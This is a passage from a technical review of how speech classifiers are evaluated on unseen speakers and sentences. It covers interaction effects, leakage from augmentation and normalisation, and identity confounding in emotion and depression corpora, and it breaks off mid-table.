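The two baselines can give quite different results. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, adapted a speech recogniser to people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy, and held back some recordings of 300 training speakers for testing. The character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts letters, was 0.75% when the same person had spoken the same sentence in training (a second take) and 1.86% when only other people had (a removed combination). For new speakers on familiar sentences it was 2.58%. A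 new speaker therefore adds 1.8 points of error compared with second takes, but 0.7 points compared with removed combinations. Removed combinations are the better baseline for most purposes, because a model can also do well on second takes by memorising one person's delivery of one sentence.

A new corpus can include some of its training speakers in the test set by design. For *CARB* (2026), a speech recognition dataset, ten people recorded training, development and test material, 40 others recorded only development material, and 88 others recorded only test material. No sentence appears in more than one part, so the dataset can be used to compare familiar and new speakers only on sentences absent from the training data.

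### When both are new

If a new speaker costs 10 points of accuracy and a new sentence costs 15, the two together might cost 25, or more, or less. The interaction measures the departure from simple addition. Write $A_{00}$ for the accuracy when speaker and sentence are both familiar, $A_{10}$ when only the speaker is new, $A_{01}$ when only the sentence is new, and $A_{11}$ when both are. The interaction is the joint drop minus the two single drops:

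$$I = (A_{00}-A_{11})-(A_{00}-A_{10})-(A_{00}-A_{01}) = A_{10}+A_{01}-A_{00}-A_{11}.$$

With accuracies of 90%, 80%, 75% and 60%, the joint drop is 30 points, the single drops are 10 and 15, and the interaction is 5. A positive interaction means that a new voice lowers accuracy more when the sentence is also new. A negative one can mean that the two effects overlap, or it can arise because accuracy has a floor. A classifier for four equally common emotions gets about 25% by guessing, so if each change alone lowers its accuracy from 95% to 55%, both together cannot reasonably lower it by 80 points, to 15%.

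Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, compared four ways of splitting emotional speech, but results for all four cells seem to be rare. Nguyen's team measured all of them, though for a recogniser and not a classifier. Their character error rates, with the same recogniser before fine-tuning for comparison, were:

| Speaker | Sentence | After fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning |
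|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 1.45% | 13.87% |
| New | Familiar | 2.58% | 16.18% |
| Familiar | New | 5.02% | 9.32% |
| New | New | 6.42% | 9.89% |

After fine-tuning, a new speaker adds 1.13 points of error, a new sentence adds 3.57, and both together add 4.97. The combined increase is 0.27 points larger than the sum of the two separate increases. This interaction is indistinguishable from zero, because each of the four error rates has a 95% interval at least 0.8 points wide.

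The same numbers give a different impression when compared as ratios. A new speaker raises the error by 78% when the sentence is familiar but by only 28% when it is new. If the two effects multiplied, the error with both new would be about 8.9%, well above the actual 6.42%. Anyone who claims that new speakers and new sentences reinforce each other therefore has to say whether they mean in percentage points or in ratios.

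The recordings in the four cells also differ in difficulty for reasons other than whether the speaker or sentence is familiar. The recogniser before fine-tuning had trained on none of these data, so the labels "familiar" and "new" do not apply to it, but the error in its column still ranges from 9.32% to 16.18%. For example, familiar sentences were often short commands. When Nguyen and colleagues matched the recordings for length, new sentences had about 1.7 times the error of familiar ones, down from 2.5 times. The Korean lipreading study matched its familiar and new sentences on duration for the same reason. The speaker effect is also biased, because test recordings of familiar speakers came from the same sessions as their training recordings and so shared the room and microphone.

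### Arora and colleagues' rebuilt command tests

*Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks* (Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of separation to spoken commands. Its main corpus was Fluent Speech Commands, which has 30,043 recordings of 97 people. The recordings use 248 phrasings to express 31 intents, such as switching on the lights in the kitchen. The classifier has to output the intent, so "turn on the lights" and "lights on" have the same label.

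The ten speakers in the original test set do not appear in training, but all of its phrasings do. All ten are native English speakers, and people with other first languages appear only in training. When Arora's team ran Google's speech recogniser on the corpus, the word error rate was 10.8% for native speakers and 27.8% for the others, so the original test set excluded the group that was harder to recognise.

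The team chose test sets by optimisation. They defined a utility, a number that is higher for a better test set, and increased it by coordinate ascent, which changes one choice at a time while holding the others fixed. Each choice here is whether to put a block of recordings, such as everything one person recorded, in the test set. A typical procedure keeps every change that raises the utility and stops when no single change helps, so it may miss a better test set that requires swapping two speakers at once. The team selected a test set of held-out speakers, then one of held-out phrasings, and divided the remaining recordings between training and validation.

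Part of the utility keeps the test similar to the training data in everything except the property under study. For two sets of shares $P$ and $Q$, such as the shares of each speaker group in training and test, the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$J(P,Q)=\sum_k (P_k-Q_k)\ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}.$$

If 30% of training speakers and 10% of test speakers have a first language other than English, the divergence $J$ is 0.27, and it is 0 if the shares are equal. For held-out speakers, the team minimised $J$ over demographic groups, reducing it from 0.88 in the original split to 0.01. For held-out phrasings, they minimised it over intents and over sentence lengths. Without this matching, accuracy might fall only because the test set had more of the difficult intents.

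They also built a harder split, for which they selected difficult voices and unfamiliar wording. For the voices, they used the errors of Google's recogniser:

$$U_{\mathrm{WER}} = S-0.05\,|I-D|-0.05\,I-0.4\,D,$$

where $S$, $I$ and $D$ are now the rates of wrong, extra and missing words. Wrong words tend to indicate speech that is hard to recognise, while many missing or extra words suggest a bad recording or a wrong transcript. Recordings with 10% wrong words and no other errors score 10, and recordings with 10% missing words and no other errors score −4.5. The formula thus favours difficult speakers without filling the test with faulty audio.

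For wording, the team used BLEU, a measure of how many words and word sequences a sentence shares with a set of reference sentences. With the settings they chose, it reduces to

$$U_{\mathrm{BLEU}} = -B\sqrt{p_1\,p_2},$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the test phrase's words that occur in the training phrases, $p_2$ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and $B$ is a correction for short sentences. Suppose the training phrases are "turn on the lights", "turn off the lights" and "switch on the lights", and the test phrase is "switch off the lights". All four words are familiar, as are two of the three pairs, so with $B = 1$ the utility is about −0.82. A phrase with no familiar words would score 0, the maximum. For both speaker tests, the team did the reverse and kept the wording as familiar as possible.

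They then trained and tested four versions of one classifier. One learned only from the command data. The other three started from layers that had learned to recognise phones and words in audiobooks, and differed in how many of those layers continued to learn.

| Test set | No pretraining | Pretrained layers frozen | Word layers fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: new speakers, familiar phrasings | 96.8% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
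| Random: both familiar | 94.6% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Unseen speakers | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| Unseen phrasings | 78.1% | 86.0% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Hard speakers | 87.2% | 90.9% | 92.3% | 91.1% |
| Hard phrasings | 68.2% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 74.1% |

All four versions did better on the original test, which has new speakers, than on the random split, which has familiar ones, probably because the original test has only native speakers. Without pretraining, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on the unseen-speaker split than on the original test, but part of that drop must come from the wider range of accents. The random split is the proper baseline, and compared with it, accuracy drops by 2.6 points for new speakers and 16.5 points for new phrasings.

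Pretraining helped much more with new phrasings than with new speakers. Between the random split and the unseen-phrasing split, scores dropped by 7.5 to 10.2 points for the three pretrained versions and by 16.5 points without pretraining. For unseen speakers, they dropped by 1.9 to 3.3 points with pretraining, about the same as the 2.6 points without it. Pretraining improved scores on the original test by at most 2.3 points, so a developer who looked only at that test might have decided it was not worth the trouble.

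A classifier can get a new phrasing wrong because it misinterprets the words, even if it recognises the sounds. Lugosch's team found that a model trained on commands with "bedroom" and "washroom" classified "bathroom" as the bedroom, presumably because the words sound alike. The model may have recognised every phone in "bathroom" without having learned that a bathroom is a washroom. Arora and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the frozen version word vectors learned from text, in which words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.3% on unseen phrasings and from 73.4% to 75.5% on hard ones, but fell slightly on both speaker tests. At least some of the loss on new phrasings therefore came from misinterpreting the language. New sentences don't pose this problem in an emotion corpus with neutral sentences, so drops on the two kinds of task are not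 directly comparable.

The rebuilt Fluent Speech Commands splits have no test in which speaker and phrasing are both new, so they cannot show whether the two shifts interact. The team did hold out both in a second corpus, Snips SmartLights. *Bidirectional Representations for Low Resource Spoken Language Understanding* (2022), which later used the harder splits of both corpora, lists 1,660 commands in SmartLights. Each command has a unique wording, so even a random split tests new phrasings, and holding out speakers makes both new. Holding out speakers lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 27.3% without pretraining, and from 88.0% to 80.9% with fine-tuned word layers. The drop without pretraining is far larger than the 2.6-point drop for new speakers on familiar phrasings in Fluent Speech Commands. That could reflect a strong interaction, but SmartLights is also about a twentieth of the size of Fluent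 Speech Commands, and it has no test on familiar phrasings that could separate the two explanations.

### Rotating the held-out speakers

With only two held-out speakers, the result depends heavily on who they are. Grouped cross-validation reduces this dependence. It divides the speakers into groups, keeping all of each person's recordings together, then trains on all groups but one and tests on the remaining group. This repeats until every group has been the test group once.

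*Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) used six such rounds, or folds, for the 24 actors of RAVDESS, with four test speakers in each. Every fold also set aside one other speaker for validation, which decides when to stop training. If the validation speaker were also a test speaker, the choice of model would favour that voice. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) uses ten folds for 126 speech samples from 52 people.

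Leave-one-speaker-out validation treats each speaker as a separate group. It leaves as much data as possible for training, so it suits small corpora such as EMO-DB, a German corpus with ten speakers. Its disadvantage is that it requires a training run for each speaker.

Sentences can rotate as well. In the example of 10 speakers and 20 sentences, five groups of two speakers and five groups of four sentences give 25 combinations. Over the 25 runs, each of the 200 recordings is in the both-new cell once, in the cell with only a new speaker four times, in the cell with only a new sentence four times, and in training 16 times. Across the runs, the three cells with a new speaker, a new sentence or both contain the same 200 recordings, which removes the differences in difficulty that complicate Nguyen's comparison. Training 25 large networks takes a lot of compute, but with a frozen encoder only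 the small final part needs retraining.

### When the speakers have no names

All these methods require speaker labels, which many collections of synthetic speech lack. *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes* uses clusters instead. The task is to identify which of four synthesisers produced a recording, in six languages. Xuan, Xiao and colleagues computed a speaker embedding for each of 11,700 recordings, grouped the embeddings with k-means, and treated each cluster as one pseudo-speaker. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres, moves the centres, and repeats until the groups settle. The researchers tried every $k$ from 1 to 100 and chose 18, around the point where additional clusters improved the fit only slightly.

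The team trained on five languages and tested on the sixth, then divided the test recordings by pseudo-speaker. A pseudo-speaker counts as seen if its share of the training and development data exceeds a threshold, which is between 7.4% and 8.5% depending on the language. The rest count as unseen, although they may well occur in training. With 18 pseudo-speakers, the average share is only 5.6%, so a pseudo-speaker with a typical share could count as unseen. The team accepted this because completely excluding the unseen pseudo-speakers from training would have left too little data.

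The scores are macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over synthesisers. A synthesiser's F1 score combines the share of its recordings that the model identifies with the share of the model's attributions to that synthesiser that are correct.

| Model | Seen pseudo-speakers | Unseen pseudo-speakers |
|---|---|---|
| XLS-R encoder with AASIST classifier | 62.83% | 67.05% |
| Hand-designed features with ResNet18 | 95.26% | 97.00% |
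| Hand-designed features with ECAPA-TDNN | 94.14% | 96.23% |

All three models scored higher on the unseen voices. Most of the difference comes from German, where ResNet18, for example, scored 86.76% on seen voices and 94.69% on unseen ones. Without German, each model's seen and unseen averages differ by about half a point or less. The team found no consistent effect of speaker and called for a study with known speakers. Because "unseen" is loosely defined, the result is weak evidence that source tracing is robust to new voices. The clusters may also reflect something other than the voice. Wang's experiments showed that speaker embeddings retain traces of wording and equipment, so they could retain traces of the synthesiser too.

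The labels for the held-out languages are certain, and the results are clearer. The ECAPA-TDNN model averaged 97.78% on its training language and 88.40% on the other five when trained on a single language. When trained on five languages, it reached 97.30% on those and 96.03% on the sixth. The greater variety of languages probably helped, but the five-language models also had several times as much training data. For the XLS-R model, the gap between training languages and other languages was about 20 points with one training language and 4 with five, but its scores were low in both cases.

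### Errors that spoil a split

Leakage means that information about the test items reaches the model through the training data and inflates the score. It can occur even in a split that looks correct. Other errors don't cause leakage, but they make the comparison between cells unfair or too uncertain to use.

**Augmenting before splitting.** Augmentation adds altered copies of recordings, for example with changed pitch, speed or noise. Baah-Mensah and Owusu found that developers of several emotion classifiers had made the copies first and then split the enlarged collection at random. If every recording has three copies and 80% of the files go into training, about 99% of the test files have another version of the same utterance in the training set. Splitting first, augmenting only the training part, and testing on unaltered recordings prevents this leak. In Baah-Mensah and Owusu's comparison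 of random and speaker-independent splits for these classifiers, only the random split still has the leak, so the difference between the two scores includes more than the effect of new speakers.

**Normalising with test data.** Developers often normalise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If they compute these values over the whole corpus, the test recordings affect the features the model is trained on. They should compute the values from the training recordings alone and apply them unchanged to the test recordings. Normalising each recording with its own average and standard deviation also avoids this problem, because it uses no data from other recordings.

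Whether normalising by speaker leaks test data is less clear. Baah-Mensah and Owusu cite a wav2vec 2.0 emotion classifier that scored 75.7% on new RAVDESS speakers with corpus-wide normalisation, and 84.3% when its developers normalised each speaker, including the test speakers, with that speaker's own recordings. Baah-Mensah and Owusu count the higher score as leaked. But this normalisation is close to the re-centring described earlier, and a system that stores a user's past recordings could do the same, though those recordings would rarely have as balanced a mix of emotions as RAVDESS. A fair report gives both scores and states how many unlabelled recordings of each new speaker the higher one requires.

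IEMOCAP, a widely used emotion corpus, consists of five sessions, each with two actors in dialogue. Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, consider it equally reasonable to hold out a whole session or a single speaker, but recommend holding out a single speaker as a common standard. Wu, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *EMO-SUPERB*, a benchmark covering six emotion corpora, object to separating dialogue partners because the actors interrupt and talk over each other. A segment assigned to one actor often contains the other's voice, so training on one partner exposes the model to the test speaker. They therefore keep all utterances of both partners in the same set. For IEMOCAP, this gives five folds, each with three sessions for training, one for development and one for testing.

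The size of this leak is uncertain. Wu's team estimates the gain from it at about 4% and credits the figure to Antoniou's team, but the figure does not appear in that team's paper. The paper does include results for one method under both kinds of validation, with an unweighted average recall of 71.05% for held-out sessions and 72.70% for held-out speakers. Leakage may not explain all of this 1.65-point difference, because holding out one speaker leaves more data for training. If researchers must hold out single speakers, using the test speaker's partner for validation would at least keep the test speaker's voice out of training.

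A published split can contain errors even when the rule behind it is correct. In Wu and colleagues' fold table for IEMOCAP, session 4 appears in both the training and the test set of the last fold, where the training set should presumably have session 5. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) repeats the entry. It is probably a misprint and may never have affected an experiment, but anyone who copied the table would test on training speakers. A few lines of code can check that no speaker appears in both sets.

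**Unequal training sizes.** Holding out more speakers and sentences leaves less training data, which usually makes a model worse on everything. Arora's rebuilt splits have two test sets instead of one, which leaves about 13% fewer recordings for training and validation than the original split. This reduction can hardly explain the results on those splits. When Lugosch and colleagues cut the training set to a tenth, the accuracy of the model without pretraining fell by 7.7 points, less than half of the 16.5 points lost on new phrasings. The problem is serious in a very small corpus. SAVEE has four speakers, so leaving one out removes a quarter of the data and voices. Researchers can fix this by testing one trained model on all cells, or by shrinking the larger training set to the size of the smaller one, as *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* does for depression.

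**Too few held-out speakers or sentences.** The cell of 8 recordings in the example has an obvious weakness, since one error changes its accuracy by 12.5 points. Recording more takes helps only up to a point. If accuracy varies between speakers with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and between sentences with $\sigma_c$, and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining variation between recordings, the standard error for $n_s$ speakers, $n_c$ sentences and $n$ recordings is roughly

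$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}} .$$

With plausible values of 10, 5 and 40 points, the standard error is 16 points for the 8 recordings. Ten takes of each would reduce it to about 9, but more takes by the same two speakers could never bring it below 7.5.

*Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) reports an emotion classifier with a recall (UAR) above 0.75 for fewer than 10% of speakers and above 0.5 for about 60%. If a researcher picked two of these speakers at random, both would be above 0.5 about 36% of the time and neither would be about 16% of the time, so the same classifier could look usable or useless depending on who was picked. Nguyen's team therefore computed its intervals by resampling speakers, not recordings. Even with 41 test speakers, many apparent improvements were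 smaller than the uncertainty, and those rarely held up on other speakers.

Adding speakers does not help if familiar and new speakers also differ in some other way. *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction* (2026) studies models that predict when a listener will respond with something like "mm-hm". Its familiar listeners come from 14 meetings and its new ones from 24 others, so a difference in score between the groups might come from the meetings. To check this, the study randomly reassigns the labels "familiar" and "new" among the meetings 20,000 times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and recalculates the difference each time. If differences as large as the real one are common, ordinary variation between meetings could explain it. The same check works for any split that puts whole sessions, rooms or recording days on one side.

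## What happens with unseen speakers

Speech classifiers are usually less accurate on speakers who are absent from the training data, and in some studies accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing. Very large drops occur in both depression detection and acted emotion recognition, but they need different explanations because a person in a depression corpus typically has one label, while an actor in an emotion corpus performs every emotion.

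### Depression, with and without the speaker in training

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* measures the effect with one fixed test set from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of clinical interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom count as depressed by their questionnaire scores. The researchers removed the interviewer and the silences, then joined every five consecutive utterances into one segment. They chose 38 people at random and used half of each person's segments as the test set, which came to 714 segments.

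They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. The first comes entirely from the 151 people who are not in the test set. The second replaces 714 of those segments with the 714 unused segments from the 38 test speakers. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 classifier labelled 97.65% of the test segments correctly when its training data included the test speakers, and 58.74% when it did not.

To judge the 58.74%, one needs to know what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. One model in the study has an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 score of 0.7077 under both training sets. If a share $p$ of the segments has a certain label and a model gives that label every time, its accuracy and precision are both $p$ and its recall is 1, so

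$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{2 \times 0.5476}{1.5476} \approx 0.7077 .$$

This model's score exactly matches the share of test segments with the more common label (391 of 714), so the model almost certainly gave the same answer every time. (The score is reported as a macro-F1, but a constant answer would have a macro-F1 of about 0.35.) The fine-tuned classifier is therefore only four points better than a constant answer on new speakers, and that difference could easily be chance. The classifier's answers for one person's segments tend to be right or wrong together, and if they always were, the standard error with 38 people would be about 8 points.

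The table gives accuracy for all the models. In each cell, the first number is from ordinary training and the second is from adversarial training, which pushes the encoder towards representations from which a second network cannot recognise the speaker. The last column is for the training set that includes the test speakers.

| Model | New speakers | Familiar speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
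| wav2vec 2.0, last layer, frozen | 54.06% / 57.59% | 76.75% / 75.85% | 95.94% / 93.78% |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer, fine-tuned | 58.74% / 62.36% | 97.65% / 94.78% | 90.95% / 67.25% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers, frozen | 64.47% / 55.90% | 76.26% / 79.55% | 96.22% / 89.36% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers, fine-tuned | 70.31% / 66.57% | 98.31% / 96.49% | 94.96% / 88.66% |
| XLS-R with hand-designed features, frozen | 57.28% / 59.38% | 62.32% / 67.09% | 8.26% / 6.16% |
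| XLS-R with hand-designed features, fine-tuned | 58.68% / 54.76% | 66.99% / 54.76% | 4.62% / 10.36% |

The best result on new speakers, 70.31%, is about two standard errors above the score from always giving the same answer. It is also the best of twelve results, so it is only modest evidence that the model detects depression in speakers it wasn't trained on.

Random guessing among 38 people would identify the speaker 2.63% of the time, so most of the wav2vec 2.0 models retained nearly all the information needed to tell who was speaking. This information alone did not ensure high depression accuracy. The frozen last-layer model identified speakers better than its fine-tuned version did, yet its depression accuracy with familiar speakers was 21 points lower. Apparently, a single linear layer could not match every voice to its label using the frozen vectors, but fine-tuning could change the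 vectors to make this possible.

The XLS-R models, which barely identified speakers, gained the least from having the test speakers in training. But they did poorly everywhere, so they may have learned little.

Adversarial training did not consistently improve accuracy on new speakers. Across the six models, this accuracy rose in three and fell in three, with an average loss of about one point. In the fine-tuned last-layer model, it rose by 3.6 points, while speaker identification accuracy fell to 67.25%, which is still about 25 times chance.

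### Identity confounding

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) calls this use of identity as a shortcut "identity confounding". An earlier clinical paper, *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017), reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors. Of these, 28 split the recordings at random, which is known in this field as a record-wise split. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise studies for which Saeb's team could extract a figure, and 13% in the studies that kept all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. In simulated data, where the team could generate any number of new people, splitting by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while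 the record-wise split greatly underestimated it.

A lower score on new people does not prove identity confounding, however. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains a debate about this. Little pointed to a set of voice recordings in which each person's values for one acoustic feature followed a different distribution. Holding out a person may then remove part of the pattern that links voice to label. The classifier fails on that person because the training data did not cover such a voice, whether or not it used identity as a shortcut. Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic system has to work on new patients, so the error on new people is the one that matters. They are right about which score to report, but the gap between scores on familiar and new people may still have the cause Little described.

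Chaibub Neto's team devised a test of whether a classifier is detecting disease or recognising people. It shuffles the diagnoses among the people, giving all of one person's recordings the same label, and then trains and tests the classifier with a record-wise split. The shuffled labels are unrelated to disease, so a classifier can predict them only by recognising people. The team applied the test to smartphone voice recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it, each with at least 100 recordings. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen recording from a patient scores higher than one from a control, which is 0.5 for guessing. With shuffled labels, the AUC was still about 0.95. The AUC with the true labels fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the classifier was recognising the men and had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's disease.

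In a finger-tapping task, by contrast, the classifier did clearly better with the true labels than with most shuffled ones, so a classifier can learn to recognize both the disease and the individual people. Scores with shuffled labels fell as the number of people grew, because more people are harder to tell apart.

The same test on the 189 interviewees would show how much of the 97.65% score could come from identity alone. A shortcut is still the more likely reason for most of the 39-point drop, because the researchers drew the 38 test speakers at random from the same corpus as the other 151, so the new voices do not differ systematically from the training voices. Little's explanation may also account for part of the low score on new speakers, since 151 people may be too few for a classifier to learn how depression sounds across different voices.

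A classifier that seems to recognize a voice may also be recognizing the recording. Each interviewee gave a single interview, so the test segments from familiar speakers have the same room, microphone position and conversation as the training segments. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, tested how much classifiers can learn from such cues by training them only on the parts of clinical recordings without detected speech. In a stuttering corpus, these parts were enough to predict the recording location with a weighted F1 (an average over classes in proportion to their size) of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for full recordings. The test speakers were new, so the classifier must have relied on something other than individual voices.

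Jouaiti and Ma's result for depression is harder to interpret. On an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, a classifier using wav2vec 2.0 vectors scored 0.74 on both silence and full recordings. But 76% of the 275 interviewees are not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The equal scores may mean that the classifier used recording artefacts in both cases, or that it learned little from the speech.

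A speaker-independent split prevents a classifier from using a test speaker's identity, but other shortcuts can remain. Little gives a hypothetical example in which all the healthy people in a corpus are younger than the patients, so the classifier can use age. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) describes a similar risk for developers who combine several small corpora. If depression is more common in one corpus than in another, a classifier can recognise the corpus by its language or recording conditions, which can help it predict the label even for a new speaker. In *Explicit Mechanistic Causal Analyses or Interventional Trials Are Required*, Little (2026) now argues that purely statistical analysis misses such associations in Parkinson's voice data, and that only causal analysis and eventually diagnostic trials can establish that an algorithm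 responds to the disease.

### The audit of emotion classifiers

The drops are as large in acted emotion corpora as in depression data. Baah-Mensah and Owusu retrained seven published classifiers on RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE, and tested each of the 21 model-corpus pairs with a random split and a speaker-independent split. Accuracy was lower with the speaker-independent split for all 21 pairs, by between 6.9 and 63.1 points. In the table, each arrow goes from accuracy with the random split to accuracy on new speakers.

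| Model | Augmented copies | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small trained classifier | No | 84.7% → 70.8% | 96.8% → 89.9% | 84.4% → 58.8% |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5% → 55.2% | 93.4% → 64.2% | 89.1% → 29.6% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7% → 36.9% | 92.5% → 54.9% | 88.1% → 25.0% |
| The same with LSTM layers | Yes | 83.1% → 41.0% | 91.7% → 55.4% | 84.4% → 24.8% |
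| The same with GRU layers | Yes | 82.2% → 38.2% | 92.3% → 53.0% | 83.3% → 28.5% |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74.2% → 52.1% | 79.0% → 60.0% | 64.4% → 33.0% |
| Transformer on spectrograms | No | 52.4% → 38.5% | 61.7% → 53.4% | 54.9% → 33.1% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu summarise each pair with two numbers. If $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy with the random split and $A_{\text{new}}$ the accuracy on new speakers, then

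$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{random}}} .$$

The convolutional network on SAVEE has the largest gap, 63.1 points, and a retention of 28%. Even that retention overstates the network's skill, because a quarter of the SAVEE recordings are neutral and a model that always answered "neutral" would also score 25%. The network's unweighted average recall on new speakers was 21%, a little better than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven emotions.

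The gap and retention mean little without the accuracies used to calculate them. A model that guesses at random is equally inaccurate on familiar and new speakers, so its gap is zero and its retention is 100%. A milder form of this appears on EMO-DB, where EmoFormer is more accurate than the spectrogram transformer on new speakers (64.2% against 53.4%) despite having a larger gap (29.2 points against 8.3) and lower retention (69% against 87%). Accuracy on new speakers matters most when choosing a classifier, while the gap shows how much the random split overstated it.

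### Where the emotion gaps come from

Baah-Mensah and Owusu's figures do not establish their conclusion that most of the published performance on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers. Because every actor performs every emotion, a model can gain from familiar speakers only if it has learned something about how each person sounds in each emotion, or if a training recording nearly matches the test recording.

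Augmented copies provide such near-matches only in the random split. On every corpus, the four models with augmentation all have larger gaps than the three without it: 36 to 48 points versus 14 to 22 on RAVDESS, 29 to 39 versus 7 to 19 on EMO-DB, and 55 to 63 versus 22 to 31 on SAVEE. The models also differ in design, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that copies contribute a large part of the biggest gaps.

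A check on a fourth corpus gave a similar result. *EARS* (2024) describes recordings of 107 people who read sentences and described images in 22 emotional styles in an echo-free chamber. Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested EmoFormer on seven emotion labels from this corpus, and its score fell from 80.4% to 49.6%. They take this as evidence that the collapse is not limited to small corpora. But the model had only 749 original recordings, one for each speaker and emotion. If the test recording is of speaker 12 sounding angry, the training data contains no other angry recording by speaker 12. A model that had memorised this speaker's voice would link it only to other emotions, making the correct answer less likely.

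So an advantage of 31 points must have another source. The original EmoFormer experiment suggests that it comes from augmenting the recordings before splitting them into training and test sets. Hasan, Nigar and colleagues (2025), in *EmoFormer*, describe augmentation as a step applied to the training set, but they report 2,621 training and 1,124 test samples. The test set alone is larger than the full set of 749 recordings, and the total is exactly five times 749, which fits one original, two copies with changed speed and two with changed pitch for each recording.

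Hasan's team reports a recall of 0.83 with augmentation but only 0.41 without it, even though a random split would still have put the same speakers on both sides. Some of that improvement could come from the larger training set, but Baah-Mensah and Owusu's version also had augmented training data and reached only 49.6% on new speakers and unaltered recordings. Results were thus better on new speakers with proper augmentation than on familiar speakers without any. The 31-point drop on EARS probably comes mostly from losing the copies.

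RAVDESS contains near-repeats even without augmentation. Major and Chatterjee note that the actors performed each vocalisation twice, so a random split often puts one take in the training set and the other in the test set. Both takes have the same speaker, sentence, emotion and intensity. This could explain part of the gaps for the three models without copies.

Another possible cause is that the speaker-independent models had fewer voices to learn from. In SAVEE, one of the four speakers is used for testing and another for validation, which leaves two for training, although Baah-Mensah and Owusu write that there are three. With the random split, models train on all four. Even a model that relied little on shortcuts would struggle to learn from two voices what anger has in common across people.

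In Saeb and colleagues' phone-sensor data, the error on a new person depended heavily on how many people the classifier learned from. Thirty people each performed the same six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, so knowing the person did not reveal the activity. Even so, with data from only two people, the error was 2% with a record-wise split and 27% when the classifier learned from one person and was tested on the other. With 30 people, the error on a new person fell to about 7%, while the record-wise error hardly changed. Most of the original gap therefore came from having too few people. Part of the remaining gap may come from the record-wise split itself, because the records were 2.56-second windows, and windows from the same stretch of walking resemble each other.

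Emotion classifiers also seem to lose less when the corpus has many actors. Kumari, Raghav and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of split on CREMA-D, which has 91 actors and six emotions, in *Hybrid CNN-embedding fusion with MFCC-SVM for speech emotion recognition*. Macro-F1 fell from 55.7% to 52.1% for a classifier on hand-designed features, from 50.2% to 42.7% for a convolutional network, and from 62.0% to 58.1% for a combination of the two. These scores are not high, but they are far above chance, so a floor effect cannot explain the small losses. If recognizing speakers accounted for most of the performance on acted corpora in general, these models should have lost much more.

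The frozen wav2vec 2.0 model in the audit also lost comparatively little. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that pretraining may have removed most speaker information from its vectors. The depression results are evidence against this, because the speaker could be identified from frozen wav2vec 2.0 vectors about 96% of the time. A more plausible reason is that the encoder had learned from 960 hours of speech before the emotion training began, so the small classifier needed fewer examples to find emotional cues that work across voices. The absence of copies also matters. The frozen model's gaps are 6 to 12 points smaller than those of the recurrent network, which also had no copies but was not pretrained.

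Its 89.9% on EMO-DB was still measured on new voices speaking familiar text, because all actors in that corpus speak the same ten sentences (*Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, 2026).

### People who express emotion differently

Some of the loss on new speakers would remain even with perfect splits and plenty of voices, because people express emotions differently. The best evidence comes from *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), for which Ihori, Yamane and colleagues recorded 800 Japanese speakers. Each speaker performed 50 utterances in each of seven emotions, reading text unrelated to the emotion. The training set has 643 of the speakers, and the test set has 79 others.

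One speech-language model can take labelled example recordings of a speaker along with the recording it has to classify by emotion. Without examples, it labelled 66.4% of new speakers' recordings correctly on average. Although it had been trained on hundreds of voices, its accuracy ranged from 37% for the worst speaker to 90% for the best. With seven examples, one for each emotion, the average rose to 75.7% and the worst speaker's score to 47%.

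A speaker may be unusual in their ordinary voice or in how that voice changes with emotion. Neutral examples show the ordinary voice, which re-centring corrects for, while emotional examples also show how the voice changes.

| Four examples of the new speaker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | 66.4% |
| All neutral | 69.9% |
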